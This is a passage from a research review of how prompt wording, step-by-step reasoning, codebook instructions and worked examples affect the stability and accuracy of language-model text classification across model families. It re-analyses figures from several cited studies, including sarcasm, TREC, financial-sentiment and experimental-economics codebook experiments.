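The two prompts that misclassify different sets of 20 reviews out of 100 have a gap of zero over the whole dataset, but they differ on 40 reviews, so the average gap per text is 0.4 and the interaction share is 100%. On average, the share was 54%, so comparing overall accuracies would miss more than half of the sensitivity. The share fell from 57% to 53% between the smaller and larger Llama models and from 66% to 41% for Qwen. In the larger models, more of the sensitivity therefore comes from prompts that are good or bad across the whole dataset, which a researcher can detect with a small labelled sample. A lower share does not by itself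 mean that total sensitivity fell.

The same thesis suggests why training on many phrasings does not simply remove the problem. Training adjusts each parameter up or down, and the direction can depend on how the prompt words the example. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the adjustments across phrasings cancelled about a fifth of their size. The conflict is less severe than the 57% suggests, because a parameter is counted even if only one phrasing pushes it in the opposite direction from the rest. The adjustments from different phrasings still pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction.

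### What could make model families differ

If models in a family shared a characteristic response to wording, they should do badly with the same prompts. Cao and colleagues found some evidence of this, but less than their figures first suggest. They ranked the 11 versions of each request by how well a model responded, and measured agreement between models with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.44 for the three Llama models, 0.55 for the two Gemma models and 0.24 for all seven models together. But W tends to be higher when fewer models take part. With m models, unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m, so two models reach about 0.5 by chance. A standard formula converts W into the average correlation between pairs of rankings:

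average correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives about 0.16 for Llama, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.11 for all seven models. A wording that suits one Llama model is therefore barely more likely to suit another Llama model than to suit a model from a different family. Family mattered more for which requests were sensitive to wording at all, with models from the same family sharing clearly more of these requests than models from different families.

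Label bias could cause differences between families, because each developer trains on a different mix of texts and a word such as "negative" may be more common in one mix than in another. One could test this directly by calibrating several models on the same set of reworded prompts and checking whether the differences in sensitivity shrink. Underspecification is a property of the prompt, so it cannot by itself explain why two models respond differently to the same wording. But its effect depends on the model. Given a bare cue, a well-tuned model may output a one-word label, while a base model may write another sentence of the review.

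Instruction tuning is the most plausible explanation for the gap that Nakamura and colleagues found between Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are similar in size and age. To confirm it, researchers would need to know which instructions each developer used and how varied their phrasing was. They can't learn this from the downloadable weights, but they can use the weights to measure label bias, examine hidden states and tune the same base model in different ways.

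Even that is not possible for the main commercial models. The *Nature* study's overview of its models leaves GPT-4's size, training data and computing power blank, and Zhou and colleagues note that OpenAI has not specified its exact method of training with human feedback. Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes or full training data of their main Claude and Gemini models either. If a Claude model's labels stayed the same under more rewordings than a GPT model's, the reason could be its size, more varied tuning instructions, a weaker bias toward certain label words, or test texts in its training data. Outside researchers can measure such a difference by running the same prompts on both models, but they cannot vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

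## Experiments comparing direct answers with step-by-step reasoning

A model that leans towards "positive" because of how a prompt ends might correct itself if it had to examine the review before choosing a label. Most experiments on reasoning do not test this, because they keep the instruction fixed and measure whether a model's labels are more accurate when it writes out its reasoning first.

The hope that step-by-step reasoning would improve text classification comes from results on arithmetic. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" to word problems and raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on one set from 18% to 79%. On a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, however, its accuracy fell from 69% to 65%. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, describe several methods from 2023 that applied step-by-step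 reasoning to text classification. One of them, CARP, has the model list clues such as keywords and tone before it reasons towards a label. Wang, Pang and Lin (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Text Classifiers*, describe their prompts as step-by-step, but the prompt they print asks only for a category, and they do not compare results with and without reasoning.

### Five datasets and seven methods

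Guo and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They report ten models in their abstract but list nine. They class four as small: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion). The large ones are GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

The five datasets are AG News, TREC, SST-2, an irony dataset from the 2018 SemEval competition, and iSarcasmEval. The irony dataset has 784 tweets that the model labels as ironic or not. iSarcasmEval has 1,400 tweets whose writers marked them as sarcastic or not.

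Two of the seven methods were direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting, with the cue "Let's think step by step". The other five were:

- Self-consistency: the model answers the chain-of-thought prompt several times, and the most frequent label wins.
- Tree of thoughts: the model proposes several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the most promising.
- Graph of thoughts: this works like the tree, but separate lines of reasoning can merge.
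- Bagging of cues: the model collects separate clues from the text, draws a tentative label from each and combines them.
- Long chain-of-thought: the model may write up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512.

The basic instruction was the same for all seven. It listed the categories without defining them and required exactly one label. This requirement conflicts with the step-by-step cue, as in the prompts of Nakamura and colleagues, but here the models did write more when given the cue. GPT-5.2 used about twice as many tokens.

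Self-consistency comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that correct lines of thought, however varied, agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones do. Taking the majority of 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. With k answers, the chosen label is the one with the most votes:

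label = the y for which the number of runs with yᵢ = y (i = 1, …, k) is largest

Suppose a model labels an ironic tweet correctly in 70% of runs. If the runs are independent, a majority vote over five runs is right 84% of the time. If the model is right in only 30% of runs, the majority is right only 16% of the time. Voting amplifies the label the model gives most often, so it reduces variation between runs but cannot correct a consistent misreading. It also uses more tokens. GPT-5.2 used 13 times as many with self-consistency as with direct answering.

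### Small models: gaps that shrink and gaps that grow

The table shows macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, first with direct answering and then with chain-of-thought. The last column gives the range between the best and worst of the four models, calculated before rounding.

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.8 → 86.7 | 74.3 → 77.9 | 80.9 → 81.5 | 78.3 → 83.9 | 8.5 → 8.8 |
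| TREC | 85.4 → 84.0 | 67.4 → 61.5 | 82.9 → 71.5 | 81.8 → 76.0 | 17.9 → 22.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 → 93.3 | 91.0 → 91.1 | 91.2 → 90.9 | 92.9 → 90.6 | 1.9 → 2.7 |
| Irony (SemEval) | 66.7 → 65.9 | 40.4 → 60.1 | 70.2 → 62.0 | 44.0 → 66.1 | 29.8 → 6.0 |
| Sarcasm (iSarcasmEval) | 51.7 → 52.0 | 28.6 → 47.3 | 62.1 → 52.2 | 32.0 → 53.0 | 33.6 → 5.7 |

On sarcasm, step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap between the best and worst of the four families from 33.6 points to 5.7. Gemma and Qwen improved by about 20 points each, but Llama, which had been the best, fell from 62.1 to 52.2. If Llama had kept its original score, the gap would still be 14.8 points, so about a third of the narrowing comes from Llama's decline.

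With reasoning, the models' accuracy on sarcasm converged to between 50% and 59%, which is poor given that random guessing would give 50%. Gemma's accuracy with direct answering was only 29%, probably because it labelled most tweets sarcastic when most were not. Reasoning may therefore have helped Gemma and Qwen mainly by weakening a bias towards one label. Calibration targets the same kind of bias without written reasoning, but Guo and colleagues did not test it.

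On TREC, all four models lost macro-F1 with step-by-step reasoning, and the range grew from 17.9 to 22.6 points. Examples of individual errors suggest that this happened because a model can justify either of two categories when the prompt defines neither. The direct label for "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" was correct (a person), but the label after reasoning was "description". Reasoning changed the label for a question about the deepest lake in the US from "entity" to the correct "location", but it changed the label for a question about a river from "location" to "entity".

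Self-consistency voting recovered some of the losses. Llama's score on TREC returned to 82.9, the same as with direct answering, but its score on sarcasm reached only 55.1. The tree method had the most extreme effects, cutting GPT-4o-mini's score on AG News from 82.8 to 48.0 and raising Qwen's on sarcasm from 32.0 to 67.7.

### Large models: small average gains

Guo and colleagues report that large models typically gain 1% to 3% from chain-of-thought and self-consistency. Their detailed results are less favourable. The table shows the change in macro-F1 relative to direct answering, in points, averaged over the five datasets.

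| Model | Chain-of-thought | Self-consistency | Long chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +3.6 | +2.9 | +5.0 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.1 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Average | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.9 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised macro-F1 in 15 of the 25 model-dataset combinations. Without DeepSeek, macro-F1 would have fallen by 0.3 points on average. The larger gains came from long reasoning on sarcasm, where Kimi improved by 12.5 points and DeepSeek by 10.3.

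Chain-of-thought affected models of the same family differently. On sarcasm, it raised Qwen3 8B's score by 21 points and Qwen3-Max's by less than one. The large models' scores did not converge as the small models' had. Their range narrowed only from 21.3 to 18.1 points on sarcasm and grew slightly on irony, from 14.4 to 15.2. The choice of model mattered more than the method. GPT-5.2's direct answers on sarcasm scored 75.0, higher than any other large model scored with any of the seven methods.

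Guo and colleagues tested two models with four worked examples in the prompt. For the smaller model, Qwen3 8B, the examples were competitive with chain-of-thought. On AG News, they raised its direct-answering score by 7.8 points, compared with 5.6 for chain-of-thought. On sarcasm, chain-of-thought helped it twice as much as the examples did, and using both gave a higher score than either alone. For GPT-5.2, the examples added no more than about 3 points on any dataset.

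### Direct answers that already contain reasoning

Gemini's losses may be weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the model probably reasoned even when the prompt asked for a direct answer. Guo and colleagues report macro-F1 per token, from which token counts can be estimated. On SST-2, Gemini used about 375 tokens per sentence when the prompt asked for only a label, while Kimi used about 10. These counts are rough, since the paper defines them as including the prompt and 10 tokens is too few for that. But a difference this large suggests that Gemini's built-in reasoning mode was on throughout, with or without the chain-of-thought cue.

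Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons of direct answers with step-by-step reasoning and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. They then gave 29 open-weight models mathematics and logic problems and asked for the final answer without any working. Depending on the benchmark, 32% to 43% of the answers were longer than 16 tokens, and roughly half to two-thirds of these long answers contained a reasoning step.

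To force a direct answer, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply and let it generate at most 16 more tokens. Chain-of-thought improved the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on competition mathematics by 16.0 points over these forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when simply asked with its reasoning mode off. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline also changed which model gained more from chain-of-thought.

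These tasks leave more room for reasoning than labelling a tweet, so the distortion in text classification may be smaller. Spontaneous reasoning also does not explain all the differences in Guo's results. Kimi's direct answers were very short, yet chain-of-thought improved its average by only 0.3 points.

### Sentiment with 2, 5 and 27 categories

A built-in reasoning mode allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can switch it on and off without changing the prompt. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) did this with seven models: four sizes of Qwen3, two of IBM's Granite 3.3, and Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral AI. The models labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, rated Amazon reviews on a five-point scale, and assigned one of 27 emotions to texts from the GoEmotions dataset.

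They also compared five models that had received extra training in reasoning with the models they started from. One pair is DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The other four reasoning models are distilled, which means developers trained a smaller Llama or Qwen model on text written by DeepSeek-R1. Extra training changes the whole model, so a lower score afterwards doesn't show that the reasoning written for a particular review led to the wrong label.

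The zero-shot results differ accordingly. The table gives the average change in F1 points. For the Amazon and GoEmotions data, this is weighted F1, in which common categories count more than rare ones.

| Dataset | Categories | Reasoning switched on in the same model | Models that improved | Reasoning-trained model compared with its base | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | +0.5 | 5 of 7 | −5.9 | 0 of 5 |
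| Amazon | 5 | +0.5 | 3 of 7 | −7.6 | 1 of 5 |
| GoEmotions | 27 | +4.3 | 6 of 7 | −2.2 | 2 of 5 |

Huang and Wang conclude that reasoning harms simple classification and helps with complex tasks. Their most striking figure, a loss of 19.9 points on IMDB, comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0 on IMDB without worked examples and 99.3 with them, so it could do the task. Perhaps it had trouble producing the required output format, which the examples illustrated. Within a single model, switching reasoning on did not reduce accuracy on IMDB on average.

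The paper describes its 42 comparisons of reasoning on and off as zero-shot, but seven models tested on three datasets give only 21. The other 21 appear to be "best-shot" results, which use whichever number of worked examples gave the highest score. The distinction matters for IMDB and Amazon, where examples often removed the advantage of reasoning. On Amazon, reasoning raised Magistral's score by 12.2 points without examples and lowered it by 0.9 points with them.

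The benefit on 27 emotions is the most convincing result, though much of it comes from Magistral, which gained 16 points. The other models gained 2.3 points on average. Reasoning can plausibly help a model distinguish similar emotions, such as disappointment and sadness. But IMDB leaves little room for improvement, since all seven models already scored between 95 and 98 without reasoning. The datasets also differ in ways other than their number of categories, such as the subject and style of the texts.

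Guo's results are evidence against using the number of categories as a measure of difficulty. Reasoning helped Gemma and Qwen most on irony and sarcasm, which have only two categories, and it made all four small models worse on TREC, which has six.

The gap between the highest and lowest scores among the seven models hardly changed when Huang and Wang switched reasoning on. It went from 3.4 to 3.2 points on IMDB, from 13.7 to 14.4 on Amazon, and from 15.5 to 16.5 on GoEmotions. Reasoning therefore does not always close the gap between models, although the gap on sarcasm nearly disappeared in Guo's experiment.

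### Overthinking

Researchers often attribute lost accuracy to overthinking, in which a model that would have chosen the right label immediately writes more text, brings in something less relevant and changes its answer. Kojima and colleagues saw this in arithmetic, where the model sometimes reached the right result, added unnecessary steps and ended with a wrong one. Huang and Wang report that on clearly positive film reviews, reasoning models often mentioned a minor weakness, such as a poor subplot, and occasionally changed the verdict because of it. In one of Guo's examples, direct answering correctly classified an article about wireless broadband in an Indian state as science and technology, but the tree method classified it as world news.

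Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on 4,845 sentences from financial news. Five to eight people with financial knowledge had labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The study used three OpenAI models, including o3-mini, which reasons internally regardless of the prompt. The table shows macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the sentences on which all annotators agreed.

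| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 89.5 | 89.0 | 79.7 |
| Label, then explanation | 86.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Short reasoning, then label | 84.1 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Long reasoning, then label | 86.6 | 79.9 | 78.4 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did best when they gave only a label, which Vamvourellis and Mehta take as evidence of overthinking. But GPT-4.1 also lost 6 points when it gave the label first and then explained it (second row), more than half of what it lost when it reasoned before answering. In these models, an explanation written after the label cannot influence it, so the request for an explanation must have changed the labels, as Atreja and colleagues also found with older models. GPT-4o lost no more from long reasoning than from an explanation after the label. Overthinking may therefore explain some of the loss, but it cannot explain all of it.

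Longer reasoning was also associated with worse results. When GPT-4.1 received the prompt for long reasoning, its macro-F1 was 82 on the fifth of sentences with the shortest reasoning and 49 on the fifth with the longest. This is only a correlation, and difficult sentences may lead to longer reasoning. In the mathematics experiments of Ariel and colleagues, models were more likely to give long answers to harder questions. The last two rows of the table provide a fairer test by comparing short and long reasoning on the same sentences. All three models scored slightly higher with long reasoning.

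Some of the apparent errors may be defensible answers to a vague question. Annotators generally labelled even a 1% rise in sales as positive, while models that reasoned at length sometimes called it neutral because so small a rise may not matter. Vamvourellis and Mehta consider that reasoning economically sound. Annotators also disagreed most over the line between positive and neutral, and GPT-4.1's labels changed most there. It labelled 24% of the neutral sentences positive when it answered directly and 36% after short reasoning. As with TREC, reasoning changed how the model interpreted categories with unclear boundaries. Defining the categories in the prompt might have prevented this, but the experiment did not include a definition.

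### One prompt template

Guo and colleagues used a single template for each dataset to exclude differences caused by the prompt, so their results show accuracy and run-to-run variation but not prompt sensitivity. Huang and Wang also used one template.

Chain-of-thought prompting usually increased variation between runs. In 32 of Guo's 45 combinations of model and dataset, the standard deviation of macro-F1 across runs was higher with chain-of-thought than with direct answering. For Llama 3.1 8B on TREC, it rose from 0.8 to 2.5 points. Seven of the 13 exceptions involve GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The overall increase fits the finding of Atil and colleagues that longer outputs are associated with less agreement between runs.

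The number of runs is also in doubt. Guo and colleagues report five runs for every combination, but GPT-5.2's standard deviation with self-consistency, the tree and the graph is 0.00 on every dataset. That is hard to believe at their temperature of 0.9, and these figures probably come from single runs. GPT-4o-mini's direct accuracy on the 500 TREC questions is 86.27%. This can't be an average of five runs, which would be a multiple of 0.04%, but it fits an average of three.

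To measure how reasoning affects prompt sensitivity, researchers need to test several wordings of the instruction, each with and without reasoning. Even if chain-of-thought raises accuracy from 80% to 83% under one wording, it might lower accuracy under another, and the spread in accuracy across wordings could grow or shrink.

The wording of the request for reasoning also affects accuracy. When Kojima and colleagues shortened "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think", accuracy on their arithmetic problems fell from 79% to 58%. The wording of the request for a direct answer can affect the measured gain from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues tried four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer. On school mathematics, changing the version reversed which of two models gained more from reasoning in 13% of pairs, because it changed how often the models reasoned without being asked.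 When Ariel and colleagues forced the models to answer directly, the order reversed in only 1% of pairs.

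## Experiments that vary the instructions and the reasoning together

Reasoning could make a model's labels depend less on the wording of the prompt, or more. To see why, let q be the instruction, x the text to classify, r the reasoning that the model writes and y the label. The probability of a label is a sum over all the reasoning texts the model might write:

P(y | q, x) = Σ P(r | q, x) × P(y | r, q, x)

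The first factor is the probability that the model writes the reasoning r, and the second is the probability that it then gives the label y. In direct answering the reasoning is empty, so only the second factor remains. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes how recent reasoning models switch between reasoning and direct answering. The parameters stay the same, but when reasoning is off, the prompt already contains an empty reasoning block, so the model answers directly.

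Suppose that when a model answers directly, it labels the review of the superbly acted, overlong film "positive" with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another, so the more likely label changes. Suppose also that when the model reasons first, it writes either a favourable assessment, after which the probability of "positive" is 0.95, or an unfavourable one, after which the probability is 0.05. If the assessment is favourable 70% of the time under both wordings, the overall probability of "positive" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68 under both, so the wording no longer affects the label.

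But the wording may also influence the reasoning. If the assessment is favourable 80% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other, the probability of "positive" is 0.77 under the first and 0.41 under the second, so the difference between the wordings grows from 0.20 to 0.36. The second factor can also depend on the wording. If the reasoning lists the good acting and the slow pace without weighing them, the model still has to pick a label much as it would have done without reasoning.

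The sum covers many possible reasoning texts, but a single run produces only one. At temperature 0, a small change in wording can lead the model to different reasoning and then to a different label.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports some evidence that models often settle on an answer before writing out their reasoning. One of its tests replaces the written reasoning with an ellipsis, and another inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the final answer stays the same, it did not depend on the written reasoning.

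*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines whether four open-weight models comply with a request or refuse it, a decision with two outcomes like many classification tasks. Turning reasoning on left 70% to 97% of the decisions unchanged. The researchers also took the beginning of a piece of reasoning, let the model continue it several times, and measured how much the outcomes varied:

variation = 4 × p × (1 − p)

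Here p is the share of continuations that end in compliance, and the maximum variation is 1. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the variation was already below 0.2, which corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. If a decision is fixed that early, a wording that initially tilts the model towards one answer will probably still affect the final label. Reasoning mostly made a model either more or less willing to comply overall, and no model consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. The equivalent in text classification would be replacing one label bias with another.

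### Three codebooks from experimental economics

Çelebi and Penczynski varied both the instructions and the reasoning, in about 703,000 requests to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4-nano and the two Qwen 3.5 models. They started from three codebooks, the written rules and definitions that human annotators had used to classify messages between players in economic experiments:

- Promises: 1,494 statements from a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The model decides whether a statement is a promise or empty talk.
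- Voting game: 493 messages, which the model sorts by the player's level of strategic thinking, from 0 to 3.
- Coordination games: 851 messages, sorted by the same kind of scale from 0 to 5.

The levels come from a theory in behavioural economics. A level-0 player does not think about what others will do, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Most people know what a promise is, but few would guess this scale from the phrase "level of strategic thinking".

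The researchers divided each codebook into classification instructions, a description of the game, the theory (for strategic thinking only) and worked examples, and varied these parts separately. Their full instructions include everything except the examples, in the codebook's own words. Their minimal prompt is a one-line instruction, such as "Classify the player's level of strategic thinking as 0, 1, 2, or 3". It states the task and the labels, so it is more detailed than the bare cues that Pecher and colleagues called minimal.

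All four models ran at temperature 0. Since some labels change between identical runs anyway, the researchers compared prompts with McNemar's test. If b texts are right only under prompt A and c texts only under prompt B, the usual form of the test is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Random changes should favour each prompt about equally often, which keeps the test statistic small. Çelebi and Penczynski count an effect as significant only if p is below 0.001, which requires a statistic of about 10.8. This threshold limits false positives across the study's many comparisons, but sizeable effects can fall short of it. Suppose two prompts disagree on 60 of the 493 voting messages, with prompt A right on 42 and prompt B on 18. The statistic is 24² / 60 = 9.6, so the effect is not significant, although the prompts differ by 4.9 percentage points in accuracy.

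### What fuller instructions and examples add

The table shows accuracy without reasoning, in per cent.

| Task | Prompt | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.4-nano | Qwen 397B | Qwen 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | Minimal | 73.2 | 60.9 | 70.5 | 64.1 |
| Promises | Full instructions | 74.2 | 64.3 | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| Promises | Full instructions and examples | 88.2 | 72.0 | 86.7 | 78.5 |
| Voting game | Minimal | 47.4 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 53.1 |
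| Voting game | Full instructions | 81.3 | 70.2 | 83.0 | 70.8 |
| Voting game | Full instructions and examples | 84.0 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 82.8 |
| Coordination games | Minimal | 49.6 | 53.1 | 43.6 | 38.8 |
| Coordination games | Full instructions | 81.0 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 64.4 |
| Coordination games | Full instructions and examples | 81.7 | 70.7 | 77.8 | 68.2 |

The researchers summarise the last row for each task as 82% to 88% agreement with human annotators "across the four models", but those figures are for GPT 5.4. The other three models range from 68% to 87%.

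On strategic thinking, full instructions raised accuracy by 16 to 34 points and changed the ranking of the models. In the voting game, GPT 5.4 was the least accurate of the four models with the minimal one-line prompt but the second most accurate with full instructions.

Full instructions widened the gap between the best and worst model from 5.7 to 12.8 points in the voting game and from 14.3 to 16.6 points in the coordination games. Adding examples reduced these gaps to 5.7 and 13.5 points.

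The parts of a codebook can partly replace one another. With only one-line classification instructions for the voting game, adding the theory alone helped a good deal, while adding a description of the game alone helped little or hurt performance. Once the theory was included, the game description also helped. With full classification instructions, neither made much difference to the two larger models. A longer prompt was not always better for the smaller models, which did best with full classification instructions and only a short version of the background.

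For promises, full instructions barely changed accuracy, but examples did. Adding 21 of them to the minimal prompt raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 16.6 points, to about 90%, slightly above its accuracy with the whole codebook. The model evidently lacked information about what the annotators had counted as a promise, and the examples supplied it better than the definitions did. This casts doubt on Çelebi and Penczynski's inference that models can often recognise a promise without further information.

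On strategic thinking, examples and definitions overlapped more. With the minimal prompt, examples raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 37.4 points in the voting game and 20.4 points in the coordination games. With the full instructions, they added only 2.6 and 0.7 points, and neither gain was significant. The codebook for the coordination games has only five examples for six levels, which may be why the examples could not replace its definitions.

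### Layout, framing and paraphrases

The researchers also made surface changes to the minimal and full prompts. For layout, they compared headings and bullet points in markdown, a simple formatting language, with four alternatives, including plain text. For framing, they added a general sentence about the task, a role such as a behavioural economist, or both. Across the three tasks, each model has 12 layout comparisons and nine framing comparisons. The researchers report the share of comparisons with a significant effect. The table shows these shares as counts, which include both increases and decreases in accuracy.

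| Model | Minimal prompt, layout (of 12) | Minimal prompt, framing (of 9) | Full instructions, layout (of 12) | Full instructions, framing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 397B | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 9B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In total, 30 of the 84 comparisons were significant with the minimal prompt and 6 of 84 with full instructions. This is the clearest evidence so far that detailed instructions make classifications more stable as well as more accurate. Longer category descriptions did not reliably have this effect in the older Llama 3 and Mixtral models that Errica's team tested.

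The framing effects had no consistent direction. With the minimal prompt, four of the five significant effects on Qwen 397B lowered its accuracy, while all four on Qwen 9B raised it. A layout or role that helps one model therefore does not reliably help another.

Çelebi and Penczynski state that surface changes have no significant effect on GPT 5.4, but their results do not support this. With full instructions, three framing effects remained. The general sentence about the task raised accuracy by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 points in the coordination games, and together with the role it raised accuracy on promises by 2.8 points. These gains are small but not negligible, since 2.9 points is about 43 of the 1,494 statements. However, they may not be pure surface effects, because the sentence names the type of game, such as "public goods game", which may help the model even when a description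 of the game follows. The role alone had no significant effect on any model with full instructions.

The counts also contradict the researchers' description of Qwen 397B as sensitive to surface changes in a way that GPT 5.4 is not. Each model had seven significant effects with the minimal prompt, and with full instructions Qwen 397B had none while GPT 5.4 had four. Qwen 9B was the most sensitive of the four models with the minimal prompt, with ten significant effects, but it had only one with full instructions.

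The researchers paraphrased the prompts by translating them into Turkish or German and back into English. Without examples in the prompt, this changed accuracy by less than one point in all four models. With examples, it occasionally affected the smaller models, but in no consistent direction. GPT 5.4 was also unaffected when the researchers lengthened the codebook by 50% to 275%, whether they added relevant explanations or the same amount of irrelevant text. It did about as well with the original codebook, which included payment details and software instructions for the human annotators.

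These results concern accuracy, so some label changes may have cancelled out. The models probably also look more stable than they would be in practice, because the researchers kept only the messages on which two human annotators agreed. On promises, the annotators' agreement before they resolved their differences was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48), so the researchers must have dropped many difficult messages. Nakamura and colleagues found that most models' labels vary more with the prompt on texts that divide human coders, and a researcher with a new collection has to classify those texts too.

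Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge that their material is a best case. The players wrote within fixed rules and with a narrow vocabulary, and the codebooks are based on formal theory. Tweets and parliamentary speeches are more varied, and many social science codebooks are closer to the minimal prompt than to the full one.

They suggest using stability to test a prompt. If formatting and paraphrasing no longer change the labels, the prompt probably contains enough information. Failing this test is a useful warning, but a prompt can pass and still lack information the model needs. With full instructions, no change in layout or framing significantly affected Qwen 397B, yet its accuracy on promises was only 66%. Adding examples raised it to 87%.

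### Reasoning with minimal and full instructions

The researchers tested reasoning with both levels of instruction, with and without examples. The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy without examples, with reasoning off and at the "high" setting, where it wrote about 750 tokens of reasoning. The accuracies with reasoning are calculated from the reported differences, so they may be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

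| Task | Reasoning | Minimal prompt | Full instructions | Advantage of full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | Off | 73.2 | 74.2 | +1.0 |
| Promises | High | 82.7 | 73.0 | −9.7 |
| Voting game | Off | 47.4 | 81.3 | +33.9 |
| Voting game | High | 35.9 | 82.5 | +46.7 |
| Coordination games | Off | 49.6 | 81.0 | +31.4 |
| Coordination games | High | 69.3 | 81.0 | +11.6 |

Reasoning reversed the difference between the two prompts on promises, widened it in the voting game and narrowed it in the coordination games. Almost all of the change was in accuracy with the minimal prompt. With full instructions, reasoning changed GPT 5.4's accuracy by no more than 1.2 points on any task, and none of these changes was significant.

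The drop from 47% to 36% in the voting game fits the idea that the prompt affects which reasoning a model writes. Without a definition of the levels, the model has to make up its own. If that definition is wrong, careful reasoning from it leads to the wrong label more reliably than a quick guess does. It is unclear why reasoning helped with an equally bare prompt in the coordination games, but the messages there may make the levels easier to work out.

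The result for promises is harder to explain, because a model that reasons should be able to use detailed rules better. GPT 5.4 may have applied the codebook's definitions more literally than the annotators did. That would also explain why examples, which show how the annotators applied the rules, helped so much on this task. The researchers did not test this explanation.

None of the increases in reasoning level from "low" to "extra high" significantly improved either GPT model. On strategic thinking, adding examples cost about as much as using low reasoning and produced gains roughly ten times as large.

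The other models gained more from reasoning when they already had full instructions, mainly on promises. In that task, accuracy rose by 6.5 points for GPT 5.4-nano, 8.4 for Qwen 397B and 9.4 for Qwen 9B, but fell by 1.2 for GPT 5.4. Adding these changes to the accuracies without reasoning puts all four models between 70.8% and 74.6%. This narrows the gap between the best and worst model from 10.9 points to 3.8, largely because the weaker models improved. In the voting game, Qwen 9B gained 10.5 points and nearly matched GPT 5.4, but GPT 5.4-nano hardly improved. The smaller models' gains on strategic thinking disappeared once the prompt contained examples.

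These experiments show how reasoning interacts with a prompt's content, but not how it affects sensitivity to wording. The minimal and full prompts differ in content, and a model should respond to a definition it has not seen before. The researchers tested reasoning with different amounts of information and with or without examples, but they tested the paraphrases, layouts and framings only without reasoning. It is therefore unknown whether GPT 5.4's remaining framing effects would shrink or grow with reasoning.

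The 64-prompt experiment by Nakamura and colleagues could have provided a partial answer. Half of the prompts contain the step-by-step cue, and the other half are identical except that they lack it. Comparing the sensitivity scores of the two halves would show whether the cue made labels more stable, but the researchers report only its small average effect on agreement with humans.

### Reasoning and stability across rewordings

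None of the published experiments described here compares current GPT, Claude and Gemini models on the same classification task, with several wordings of the instruction and with reasoning on and off. The closest tests use older or smaller models, reword the input text instead of the instruction, or involve another kind of task.

#### Older models and changed texts

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, compared an ordinary instruction with a chain-of-thought prompt on five datasets, including SST-2 and RTE. They kept the prompt fixed and altered parts of the text to be classified. For a text with n altered versions, they calculated:

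sensitivity = 1 − (number of times the most common label appears) / (n + 1)

If a text and nine altered versions receive "positive" seven times and "negative" three times, the sensitivity is 0.3.

| Model | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, chain-of-thought | Sensitivity, instruction | Sensitivity, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.5% | 77.6% | 0.190 | 0.264 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 56.4% | 61.8% | 0.256 | 0.294 |
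| Flan-T5-11B | 81.3% | 79.4% | 0.233 | 0.251 |

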